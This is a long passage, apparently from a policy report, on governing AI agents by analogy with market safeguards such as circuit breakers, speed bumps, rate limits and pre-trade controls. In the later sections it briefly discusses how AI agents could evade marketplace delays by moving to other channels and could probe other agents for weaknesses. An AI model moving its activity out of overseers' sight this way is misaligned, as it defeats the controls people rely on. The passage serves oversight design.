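OpenClaw's code is still easy to change. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, altered its memory, plugins, security and collaboration features (InfoQ, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, 2026). *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reported that 933 people contributed and that the developers went nearly seven weeks without a release to finish the version. The developers had outgrown their original architecture and rebuilt much of it.

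The copies already running are harder to change. A new version affects only the computers whose owners install it, and nobody can recall open-source code once others have copied it. No company fully controls the project, which Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes as still run by volunteers.

Muse, the personal agent that Meta announced on 8 September 2026, by contrast runs on virtual machines in Meta's cloud (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026), so Meta could in principle change or stop every copy at once. This complicates Collingridge's advice to prefer many small units. Thousands of separately run agents give people more designs to choose from, but they are much harder to correct together than half a million agents on one company's servers. However, Meta's users and revenue may make the company reluctant to correct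 its agents.

Design conventions have already spread beyond the project that invented them. OpenClaw keeps the rules for an agent's behavior in a text file named SOUL.md, which both the user and the agent can edit, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Meta's agent, Muse, had a nearly identical version of the file, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Decoder. A Meta executive said his team had found OpenClaw's design "exactly right". This looks like the start of entrenchment by competition, in which rivals refine one design. But a text file is easy to replace until other software depends on it.

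Shared protocols, the formats in which agents exchange messages, will likely become hard to change sooner. In 2025, Google published Agent2Agent for communication between agents and the Agent Payments Protocol for purchases. A merchant who adopts a new payment format gains nothing until customers' agents use it too, so each side waits for the other. No central authority on the open internet can order everyone to switch at once. But in mid-2026 companies still rarely connected agents on purpose, so there was time to change the protocols before many firms depended on them.

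Agents increasingly write the software too. traeai's profile of an OpenClaw maintainer, *什么是 Vincent Koc*, describes groups of agents working on the project in parallel, fast enough to hit GitHub's hourly limits. Fast rewriting could weaken entrenchment, since developers could adapt a large program to a new rule in days. But if people no longer read most of the code, they may not know what else a change will break.

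### Acting early without fixing the design

Early rules can easily lock in the wrong design. A detailed rule about OpenClaw's plugins written in January 2026 would have described software that its developers had largely rebuilt by August. Companies that had spent money complying might then have defended the old design, making the rule hard to change. But waiting is also risky, because a design can spread quickly. Within ten months of OpenClaw's appearance, its design had reached one of the world's largest technology companies.

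Each argument is right about a different kind of rule. Rules about an agent's internal workings require knowledge that nobody has at the start, so they should come later or carry an expiry date. Rules that keep later correction possible require much less foresight. Reid and colleagues call identity, logging and shared records foundational because other controls depend on them. They also want an identifiable party to answer for each agent. A regulator will need to know which agents caused a harm and whom to contact, whatever the harm turns out to be.

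Such rules also have drawbacks. A register of agents and their owners could expose private information, or give the company that runs it power over everyone else. A poorly designed register could also become entrenched, so it should be easy to replace. But the problem with delay is easier to see here than for most rules. In November 2025, requiring every agent to name a responsible person would have meant changing one new program. By September 2026, it would also have meant updating every copy of OpenClaw already running on someone's computer.

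## Do circuit breakers calm markets or hasten the fall?

Since 1988, stock exchanges have used circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices reach a set threshold. Much of the argument about them concerns the magnet effect, the tendency of prices to move faster toward a threshold because traders expect a halt. If the effect is strong, a circuit breaker helps cause the falls it is meant to stop.

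### From the 1987 crash to today's rules

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 22.6% in a day. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that trading had broken down anyway as liquidity ran out, so the real choice was between planned halts and "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges adopted their first planned halts that year. They have since redrawn them several times, as a panel of exchanges and trading firms recounted in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021):

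| Adopted | Index | Triggers | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | Falls of 250 and 400 points (12% and 19%) | 1 and 2 hours |
| 1997 | Dow | Falls of 350 and 550 points (about 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 and 60 minutes |
| 1998 | Dow | Falls of 10%, 20% and 30% | From 30 minutes to the rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

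Triggers fixed in points required smaller percentage falls as the index rose. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for half an hour at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow was down 350 points, or only 4.54%. When trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second trigger shut the market for the day. SEC staff found that the Dow had fallen as far in percentage terms on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that buyers had run out. The second trigger was close to the first and would end the day's trading, so it may have added to the selling after the first halt.

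The exchanges then set much wider triggers, which were too wide to halt trading in the Flash Crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%. The present levels are a compromise.

If the S&P 500 closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's circuit breakers trigger at 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. A central data processor checks the index every second. At either of the first two levels, trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes, and then each share's home exchange reopens it with an auction. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall to the third level, at any time of day, closes the market for the rest of the day.

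### Price bands for single shares

The pauses for single shares that the SEC approved in June 2010 were a stopgap. In April 2011 the exchanges filed a plan to replace them with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, according to the Federal Register's *Joint industry plan order approving the eighteenth amendment* (2019). The system prevents trades outside a band around each share's recent price. The band is centered on a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the preceding five minutes, according to a notice reproduced by Justia (2024).

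The LULD Plan's website gives the example of a $25 share with a 5% band, which can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest asking price is $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". Trading continues normally if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the home exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes, and it may extend the pause by another five.

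The band follows the price, so it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. When a share falls steadily, its five-minute average is roughly its price two and a half minutes ago. A 5% band therefore stops a share from falling faster than about 2% a minute, but allows a slower fall to continue all day. The band would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture in 2010. The market-wide triggers are measured from the previous day's close, so they limit how far the market can fall.

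### The case for halts, and an early warning

In a fast fall, a buyer who thinks a share is cheap can't be sure at what price an order will go through. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that this risk drives well-informed buyers away just when they are needed. A halt gives them time to see how many buy and sell orders are waiting. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) also describes Madhavan's 1992 proposal that a troubled market should switch to periodic auctions. Unlike a complete halt, auctions would still produce trades, which convey information.

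In a classic 1994 warning, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued that investors who must trade on a given day will trade early if they expect a halt to lock them out. A fund that must raise cash by evening will sell before the halt, even though fewer buyers are ready then, and if many funds do this, they trigger the halt.

### How a known threshold can pull the price down

Subrahmanyam's theory assumes that investors are in a hurry to trade but doesn't explain why. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which the circuit breaker itself causes the hurry.

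An earlier version, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), has two investors who disagree about how fast a company's payout will grow. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more shares. The share price lies between their valuations, closer to the richer investor's. If the price falls by a set percentage, the stock market closes until the end of the period.

An optimist who still owes money when the market closes cannot sell if the news gets worse, and could lose everything. So the optimist has to sell enough shares before the close to repay the debt. The only buyer is the pessimist, who will buy only at a price they think is fair. The price at the close therefore equals the pessimist's valuation, even if the pessimist owns little of the wealth.

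Both investors know this in advance, so the price starts to fall before the market closes. Suppose the optimist values the share at $100 and owns 80% of the wealth, while the pessimist values it at $90. Without a circuit breaker, the price would be about $98. With one, it is roughly $98 minus $8 times the probability of a closure, or $96 if that probability is 25%. If bad news then lowers both valuations by $1 and raises the probability to 50%, the price falls by $3 to $93. The price is now closer to the threshold, so the next piece of bad news is more dangerous.

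This is why volatility, the size of price swings, rises near the threshold. The effect is larger when the pessimist owns less, because the price then has further to fall. Price records from before the breaker existed do not contain the effect, so a tight threshold looks safer than it is to whoever sets it. Even a sound statistical forecast can become wrong once the rule based on it takes effect.

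The 2017 version concluded that the breaker made investors worse off, but the published version finds that the effect depends on why investors trade. Some trade to share risk, as when a pension fund that needs cash sells to one that doesn't, and a halt harms them by blocking these trades. Others trade on mistaken beliefs and harm themselves on average, so a halt can protect them. An exchange cannot tell from an order why the investor is trading.

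In the model, a halted market stays closed until the end, whereas most real halts are short. If price changes in different minutes are independent, the typical size of the total change grows with the square root of time. A trader who can't trade for 15 minutes of a 390-minute trading day therefore faces only about a fifth of a full day's risk. The pull toward a threshold should be strongest when crossing it ends trading for the day.

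### China's four-day experiment

In January 2016 China's securities regulator introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both levels, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both again, and the whole session, including the halt, lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day. Like the New York breaker that had failed in 1997, the Chinese one had a second, final trigger just beyond the first.

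*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) found a magnet effect in high-frequency data on the index and on individual shares. For a small group of shares that rose to their daily price ceilings during the collapse, the pull of those ceilings was, by one measure, six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger. Investors apparently also hurry to buy shares when they may soon be unable to.

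But the evidence comes from two days on which investors had other reasons to sell, so we cannot tell how much of the fall the breaker caused. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, blames the threshold, which the regulator had set narrower than the American one. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that a market as volatile as China's needs a wider band than the American one.

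### The American halts of March 2020

The US market-wide breaker had stopped trading on only one day before 2020. Then, as the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% trigger four times in ten days:

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
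| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts calmed the market and that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index kept falling after each halt and turned at levels that had little to do with either trigger. On 11 March it fell 6.07% but did not reach 7%. One member had sat on an advisory body that recommended a 10% trigger in 2016, partly because of what happened in China. That member changed position after seeing the new data.

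This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The magnet effect concerns how prices move as they approach a threshold, and a 7% halt can happen only once a day, so we can learn little about whether that threshold attracts prices from what the index did after the halt. On three of the four days there was hardly any approach to study, because bad news had arrived overnight and the halt came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening (after one second on 16 March). The exception was 18 March, when the index slid toward the threshold over a couple of hours. In the minutes before that halt, the quantity of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January's level for most types of share, which is evidence against a panic.

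After the reopening auctions, second-to-second price swings quickly fell to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. The working group took this as a sign that the halts had helped. But prices usually swing most in the first minutes of the day, so some calming would have come anyway on the three days when trading halted soon after the open.

Other researchers have used finer data and disagree. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March halts. Chen and his coauthors studied every transaction in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from its nearest trigger. Vereckey reports that as the market approached a trigger, trading volume rose, large falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate. This method isn't limited to the few days with actual halts.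 But the market gets close to a trigger only when the news is bad, and bad news raises volatility by itself.

Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before the March halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them. If so, the halts did little harm but were unnecessary.

### Thousands of small interruptions

Market-wide halts are so rare that a few days dominate the evidence on them, but interruptions in single shares are far more common. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 such interruptions on two large European trading venues. Aggressive orders, trading activity and volatility all gradually declined near the threshold, whereas a magnet effect would have made trading more hectic. When prices were falling, they began to recover before the interruption. The results were the same whether or not the venue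 published its thresholds, and at different levels of high-frequency trading.

Price limits, an older kind of safeguard, gave a similar result. Chinese exchanges don't allow most shares to trade more than 10% above or below the previous day's close. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used data on all the main Chinese-listed shares from 2000 to 2011. For days when a share reached its limit, it estimated how the chance of a further move in the same direction changed as the share approached that limit. It found that price moves cooled, more strongly before lower limits than before upper ones. For shares rising to their limit in a falling market, for example, the average price change per trade shrank from 0.19% fifteen trades before the limit to 0.13% at the last trade. Part of this may be mechanical, since a share just below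 its upper limit has little room left to rise.

These results fit the theory better than they seem to. An investor who cannot sell one share for a few minutes can usually sell another, or wait. A price limit doesn't stop trading, because anyone may still trade at the limit price. An investor who expects the entire market to close until the next day has none of these alternatives.

Sifat and Mohamad describe the overall evidence as mixed. They attribute this to differences between exchanges' rules, the rarity of market-wide halts, and early research that used daily prices, which can't show what traders did in the last minutes before prices reached a threshold. Their survey predates most of the research on March 2020, which is also inconclusive.

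### Halts in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, Japan's exchange briefly halted trading in share-index futures. South Korea has since provided much more evidence. Its circuit breaker is triggered by falls of 8%, 15% and 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The first two triggers each stop trading for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction, and the third closes the market. On 6 November 2026 the main index, the Kospi, fell more than 8% within three minutes of the opening, and the Korea Exchange halted the market for the tenth time that year, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

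The United States had market-wide halts on only five days between 1988 and 2020. Korea's first trigger requires a larger fall than the American one, so the difference in how often trading halts must come mainly from how much the two markets move. A threshold that is reached only in emergencies in one market can therefore be reached routinely in another.

Korea also has a milder safeguard called a sidecar, which suspends either buy or sell orders from trading programs for five minutes when share-index futures move sharply. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that the exchange had used it 72 times that year by late July. On 28 and 29 July it suspended program selling, but prices kept falling until the market-wide breaker halted trading. Critics told Lee that orders pile up during the suspension and that investors rush to sell before it starts.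 The economist Shin Se-don replied that the market had overheated and a fall was inevitable. The events of those two days are consistent with both views. They show that suspending program selling for five minutes was not enough to stop the fall, but they don't show that the sidecar made it worse.

The next episode is just as hard to interpret. On 15 October the exchange halted its second market, the Kosdaq, which closed more than 7% down. The next day the index rebounded by over 5%, and the exchange suspended program buying, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). Sellers may have overreacted, or the news may have improved. Im (2026), in *Do Korea's sidecars still work?*, points out that it is impossible to tell from the price alone whether a move reflects a real disruption or just a brief adjustment or one large program trade.

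### Tripping on volatility instead of price

One response is to trigger halts on something other than the price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) models a market in which investors' expectations of a halt affect the price, and finds that a price trigger pulls the price toward it. In the model, a volatility trigger reduced the harm. Under such a rule, a steady 8% decline over a day would not cause a halt, but violent swings around an almost unchanged price might. Chen similarly recommends looking for direct signs of disorderly trading.

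A volatility trigger has two weaknesses. Real news also raises volatility, so the opening of 16 March 2020 would probably have tripped it as well. Volatility also takes time to measure. If price changes follow a normal distribution, an estimate from five one-minute changes is typically off by about a third. Using fifty changes reduces the error to a tenth but takes fifty minutes. Measuring every second is quicker, but it mostly picks up small jumps between buying and selling prices. A rule-maker must therefore accept either more false alarms or a later halt.

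### When a pause helps

A trading pause helps most when the reason for selling fades during it. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated 1,000 traders in a share worth 10,000. For a time, some of their orders turned into mistaken sales. Without any safeguard, the price fell by about 2,050. With a circuit breaker that tripped when the price moved 100 within 10,000 steps, it fell by 315, because many of the mistaken orders never reached the market. A price limit with the same settings worked equally well.

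With a tighter range of 20 over 2,000 steps, the breaker held the fall to 207, while the price limit held it to 302. Unfilled sell orders collected at the limit price, and buyers had to work through them before the price could recover. In this simulation the share's true value never changes, so stopping the fall is always right. Mizuta and Yagi claim the breaker's advantage only for mistaken orders in single shares.

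The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 came close to meeting these conditions, since the selling was feeding on itself. When prices fall because of a pandemic, a 15-minute halt doesn't remove the cause. It can make the fall more orderly by letting buyers gather for an auction, but investors still have to find a lower price.

Closely linked markets also have to stop and restart together. On 24 August 2015, the price bands for single shares and funds set off 1,278 trading halts. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single one. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that nearly half of the funds' underlying shares had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange when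 it opened that morning. Without prices for those shares, fund prices plunged, which set off more halts. According to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016), differences in when and how exchanges responded made matters worse.

Part of the remedy was to change how trading restarts after a halt. Some exchanges limited how far a fund's price could move in a reopening auction, and extended the auction if orders didn't balance within that range. The working group found that in March 2020, funds with this protection were less likely to be halted again soon after reopening.

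Even then, the CME learned of each halt from the New York Stock Exchange on a conference line and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Over the four days, traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays. The CME has since had futures reopen five minutes before shares, so that investors have a price to go by.

Crypto exchanges have no shared trading halt. Many let customers take positions much larger than the money they put up, and close those positions automatically once losses have used up that money. On 10 October 2025, after a new US tariff threat against China, these forced sales spread across many exchanges, and nobody had the authority to stop them all. A single exchange could have halted trading, but its customers would then have been unable to sell there while prices kept falling elsewhere.

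## Does slowing every participant down make a market safer?

A speed bump is a small, deliberate delay before orders take effect. It works all day, unlike a circuit breaker, which acts only when prices reach a threshold. Several exchanges have added or proposed speed bumps since the mid-2010s to protect slower traders from faster ones. Stopping a crash is a different problem, though people often discuss the two together.

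### The race for a stale quote

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a share and earns the difference between its two prices, called the spread. Suppose one is offering 100 shares at $10.01 when share-index futures jump in Chicago and the share becomes worth $10.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, which is now stale. Five rival firms see the same news at the same moment and send orders to buy.

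The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a rival's order arrives 7 microseconds (millionths of a second) before the cancellation, the rival buys at $10.01 and makes $9. If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker wins one race in six and loses $7.50 per race on average. The market maker quotes a wider spread to recover this loss, so ordinary investors pay more.

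These races don't appear in ordinary market records, which show only the winner. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, including failed ones, such as cancellations that came too late. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

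Each race was worth only about £2. Together, the races cost about half a basis point (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent) when averaged over all trading outside them, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors were paying a spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. They estimate a cost of $5 billion a year across share markets worldwide, but they extrapolated that figure from nine weeks of London data to markets with other rules.

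### What each kind of delay changes

IEX, which became an American stock exchange in 2016, delays every incoming order and cancellation by 350 microseconds. Most of the delay comes from a coil of optical fiber, which has been 44 miles long since 2024, according to IEX's *The Speed Bump*. The coil alone would not help the market maker in the example. Its cancellation would pass through the same fiber as its rivals' orders, and a rival 7 microseconds ahead would stay ahead.

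The protection works because IEX receives other exchanges' prices without the delay and can change some customers' orders itself. IEX's *Breaking Down M-Peg and D-Peg* (2021) describes a customer whose order follows the best buying price on any exchange, currently $10.00. That price drops to $9.99 elsewhere, and a fast seller tries to sell to the customer at $10.00. News takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' New Jersey data centers, according to Rosenbaum's appeals court opinion in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). IEX can therefore lower the order to $9.99 before the seller's order leaves the coil.

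IEX also makes a forecast for some orders. For example, if the number of exchanges showing the best buying price drops from four to one within moments, IEX's software predicts that the price is about to fall and gives those orders less generous prices for two milliseconds. Like Stop Logic at the CME, the software forecasts only a moment ahead.

The evidence for slowing every participant down is encouraging but incomplete. IEX cites research by the SEC economist Edwin Hu, who found that after IEX became an exchange, market quality improved for the shares it had already traded heavily. Aldrich and Friedman (2018), in *Order Protection through Delayed Messaging*, model such delays and find that they can reduce trading costs but typically raise queuing costs.

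In September 2025 the SEC approved IEX's plan to extend the design to options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. When one share's price moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of option prices, and any it hasn't yet updated are stale. Citadel Securities, which accounts for about 30% of American trading in share options, challenged the approval in court, arguing partly that the design discriminates unfairly. The court rejected the challenge in May 2026.

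Other exchanges delay only orders that would trade immediately, which gives market makers time to cancel. TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds in September 2015 and exempted certain large orders meant to rest in its book. The market maker in the example would win nearly every race under such a rule. But an investor who tries to accept an offer may find it gone, because the market maker had a few milliseconds to watch other exchanges and withdraw it.

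Researchers disagree about whether Alpha's delay raised trading costs across the Canadian market. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, 2017) found that market makers on Alpha gained while trading in the market as a whole became more expensive. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no effect on market-wide costs. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, which makes the delay's effect harder to isolate.

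Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose a more thorough change called frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, match them all at a single price, then repeat the process. The order of arrival within each batch would not matter.

In the same race as before, the cancellation still arrives 7 microseconds after the fastest buy order. Both almost certainly arrive within the same tenth of a second, so the offer is gone before the auction starts. The rival gets the shares only if the batch closes during those 7 microseconds, a chance of 7 in 100,000. If a second rival's order also arrives in time, the two must bid against each other, which pushes the price toward $10.10. Even a market maker that was a millisecond slower than its rivals would cancel too late in only one race in a hundred, so firms would have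 much less reason to pay for faster equipment.

Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change on 23 March 2020, switching from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2020) found that trading became more expensive after the switch, as the theory predicts. However, the switch came in the middle of the coronavirus crash, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the crash, and Taiwan's auctions were 50 times as far apart as those in the example.

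### How long a delay would have to be to slow a crash

None of these delays, not even Taiwan's five seconds, gives a person much time to act. IEX's delay of 350 microseconds is a thousandth of the time it takes to blink, as Bollerman notes in *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*. It would have made no practical difference to the selling program of 6 May 2010, which set its pace by the previous minute's trading volume.

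In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues suggest that batch auctions might make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting in the order book to absorb a sudden sale. That is plausible, but it assumes market makers stay when prices plunge, and many of them withdrew during the 2010 flash crash.

Delaying every order would slow a feedback loop but wouldn't necessarily stop it. Suppose traders react to one another every 10 milliseconds, and each round of selling is 10% larger than the last. The selling grows a hundredfold in about 48 rounds, or half a second. A delay makes each round take longer, but the next round is still 10% larger.

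Delays also expose market makers to price changes while they wait for a cancellation to take effect. The last column of the table shows the typical size of such a change for a share that typically moves 2% in a trading day:

| Delay added to every order | Time for selling to grow a hundredfold | Typical price change during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 seconds | None |
| 350 microseconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.02 basis points |
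| 0.1 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.4 basis points |
| 1 second | 49 seconds | 1.3 basis points |
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4.1 basis points |

A supervisor who needs five minutes to notice the selling and stop it would need a delay of about six seconds. In six seconds the price typically moves about 3 basis points, roughly the whole spread that investors paid in London. Market makers would have to charge much more or leave, and a cascade could start more easily with fewer orders in the book. Batch auctions cause less of this problem because traders can cancel their orders until the auction begins.

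Delaying everyone also delays the buyers who would have ended a fall in prices. If all reactions take twice as long and nothing else changes, the price follows the same path at half the speed. The delay gives an advantage to whoever is exempt from it, which at IEX is the exchange's own software. With a delay of several seconds, the exempt party could be a supervisor with authority to halt trading, because a supervisor's effectiveness depends on how quickly it responds compared with how fast the trouble grows.

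In practice a delay would also change how strongly traders react. The fast traders of 2010 might have passed fewer contracts to one another if forced to hold each one for several seconds. But traders working from older prices may sell more than they would if they knew the price was already recovering.

### Delaying AI agents

An AI agent may take several seconds over a single step, so a delay of microseconds would be pointless. A delay long enough to matter would greatly slow negotiations if it applied to every message. If each step takes five seconds, two agents can negotiate a purchase in 50 messages in about four minutes. A one-minute delay on each message would raise that to about 54 minutes, whereas delaying only the final payment would add one minute.

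But some loops run through messages. If each agent passes a false rumor to two others, and each step takes five seconds, the rumor can reach a million agents in twenty steps, or 100 seconds. Delaying every message by one minute would increase this to about 22 minutes, while delaying payments would not slow the rumor at all. Whoever chooses where to put the delay therefore needs some idea of how the harm will spread.

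Delaying transactions also does not provide the staff to review them. If agents submit 10,000 payments an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, the reviewer can check about 1% of them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues similarly warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that human checks may become infeasible at high volumes. In that case, a program has to pick out the suspicious payments, or someone has to be able to cancel a payment if the customer complains before the delay ends.

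### Rate limits and small charges

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose marketplaces in which software would impose such limits on unusually active agents, or on one part of the market, before resorting to a full pause. Rate limits stop runaway growth in the number of actions, though they don't reduce the harm of any one action. A thousand agents limited to ten orders a minute each can send at most 10,000 orders a minute, however strongly they react to one another. An owner could get around this by running more agents, so the marketplace would also need a record of who owns each agent.

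Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny charge on each interaction, modeled on proposed taxes on financial transactions. They worry that when acting costs an agent almost nothing, it may flood others with offers or probe them endlessly for weaknesses. Suppose one probe in a million succeeds and earns $50. Each probe is then worth 0.005 cents on average, so a charge of 0.01 cents makes probing unprofitable. A purchase that takes 200 messages would cost only two cents more.

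The charge fails when more is at stake. If a successful probe earned $10,000, each attempt would be worth a hundred times the charge. In a panic, an owner who fears losing everything will pay a fraction of a cent to withdraw first. A charge might have discouraged the fast traders of 2010 from passing contracts around for tiny profits, but it would hardly have affected the large selling program, which sold regardless of price. The charge also penalizes caution, because an agent that checks a seller's identity and compares three offers sends more messages than one that buys at once.

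A fee can target the harm more directly. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that agents clutter with repetitive text, making it slower and less accurate for everyone. An agent would pay a high fee to add text that was 95% redundant and a low fee to add something new. But this works only where software can measure the damage, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is sometimes useful.

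### Moving to faster channels

Delays and charges work only where agents can't easily avoid them. An exchange can slow every order because every order has to reach its computers. Reid and colleagues explain that a company can impose controls on all its own agents, and organizations that share a platform can agree on common rules, but the open internet has no central authority to impose them. If a marketplace delayed messages, agents could negotiate by email and return only to pay, and the marketplace would see less of their activity than it did before.

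Tomašev and colleagues would therefore separate such marketplaces from the open internet and monitor every connection. They concede that this conflicts with the purpose of the agents, which are valuable because they can affect the outside world.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer one without them. They propose a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for, but admit that it is not always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance. If a marketplace slows all its agents equally, none of them loses customers to a faster agent there, but the marketplace may lose customers to a faster marketplace.

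IEX faced the same problem but had help from its regulator. American exchanges generally may not trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange, and the SEC (2016) decided that this rule covers prices that take slightly longer to reach. Katten's *SEC Approves IEX as a National Securities Exchange* reports that SEC staff considered delays of up to a millisecond negligible because orders already faced delays of that size when traveling between exchanges. Even so, IEX handled only a little over 2.5% of American stock trading when Markets Media published *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange*.

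That help may not last, because in June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule on best displayed prices, as reported in Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. Without the rule, other exchanges could ignore a better price at IEX. A slow marketplace for AI agents would start without any such rule, so it would have to offer customers something else in return for the wait, such as lower losses from fraud.

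## Can limits on each participant bound the damage?

Markets cap how often participants may act. They also limit how much each participant can risk, mainly through pre-trade controls, which automatically block orders that exceed set limits before those orders reach the market.

### The checks an order passes

Around 2010, some American brokers let customers with fast trading programs send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no check on the way. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) calculates the danger of this "naked" access. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, it will have entered orders worth $720 million by the time someone notices two minutes later. The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which ended naked access. The European counterpart is the European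 Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Between them, the two rules cover these safeguards:

| Safeguard | How it works | Example of what it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Compares an order's price with the market's | An offer to sell a $20 share for 20 cents |
| Size | Compares an order's value or number of shares with a maximum | An order for a million shares instead of a thousand |
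| Duplication | Compares an order with others just sent | The same order sent 500 times |
| Credit or capital | Adds up what one customer, or the whole firm, has at stake | Many small orders that together exceed what the customer can pay |
| Position | Compares what a trader holds with a maximum | A program that keeps buying |
| Kill switch | Cancels all of a firm's waiting orders at once | Waiting orders that the other checks let through |

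The American rule requires the first four. The European regulation adds the last two and a throttle that switches a trading program off after a set number of repeated executions. The program stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires trading venues to run their own price and size checks.

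In the United States, the broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control", even if the customer wrote the trading program and runs it. The broker may hand over particular checks only to a customer that is itself a registered broker and can apply them better. Customers want speed and every check adds a small delay, so a customer that controlled its own limits would have a reason to loosen them.

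There is also a technical reason to keep the check outside the trading program. A program with a wrong count of its own trades will pass that count to any check built into it. A separate check can count the orders as they leave, and it can be very simple because it doesn't depend on the program's trading strategy.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because it had no adequate check at that last step. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a feature the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

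Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The old feature, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped the router from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

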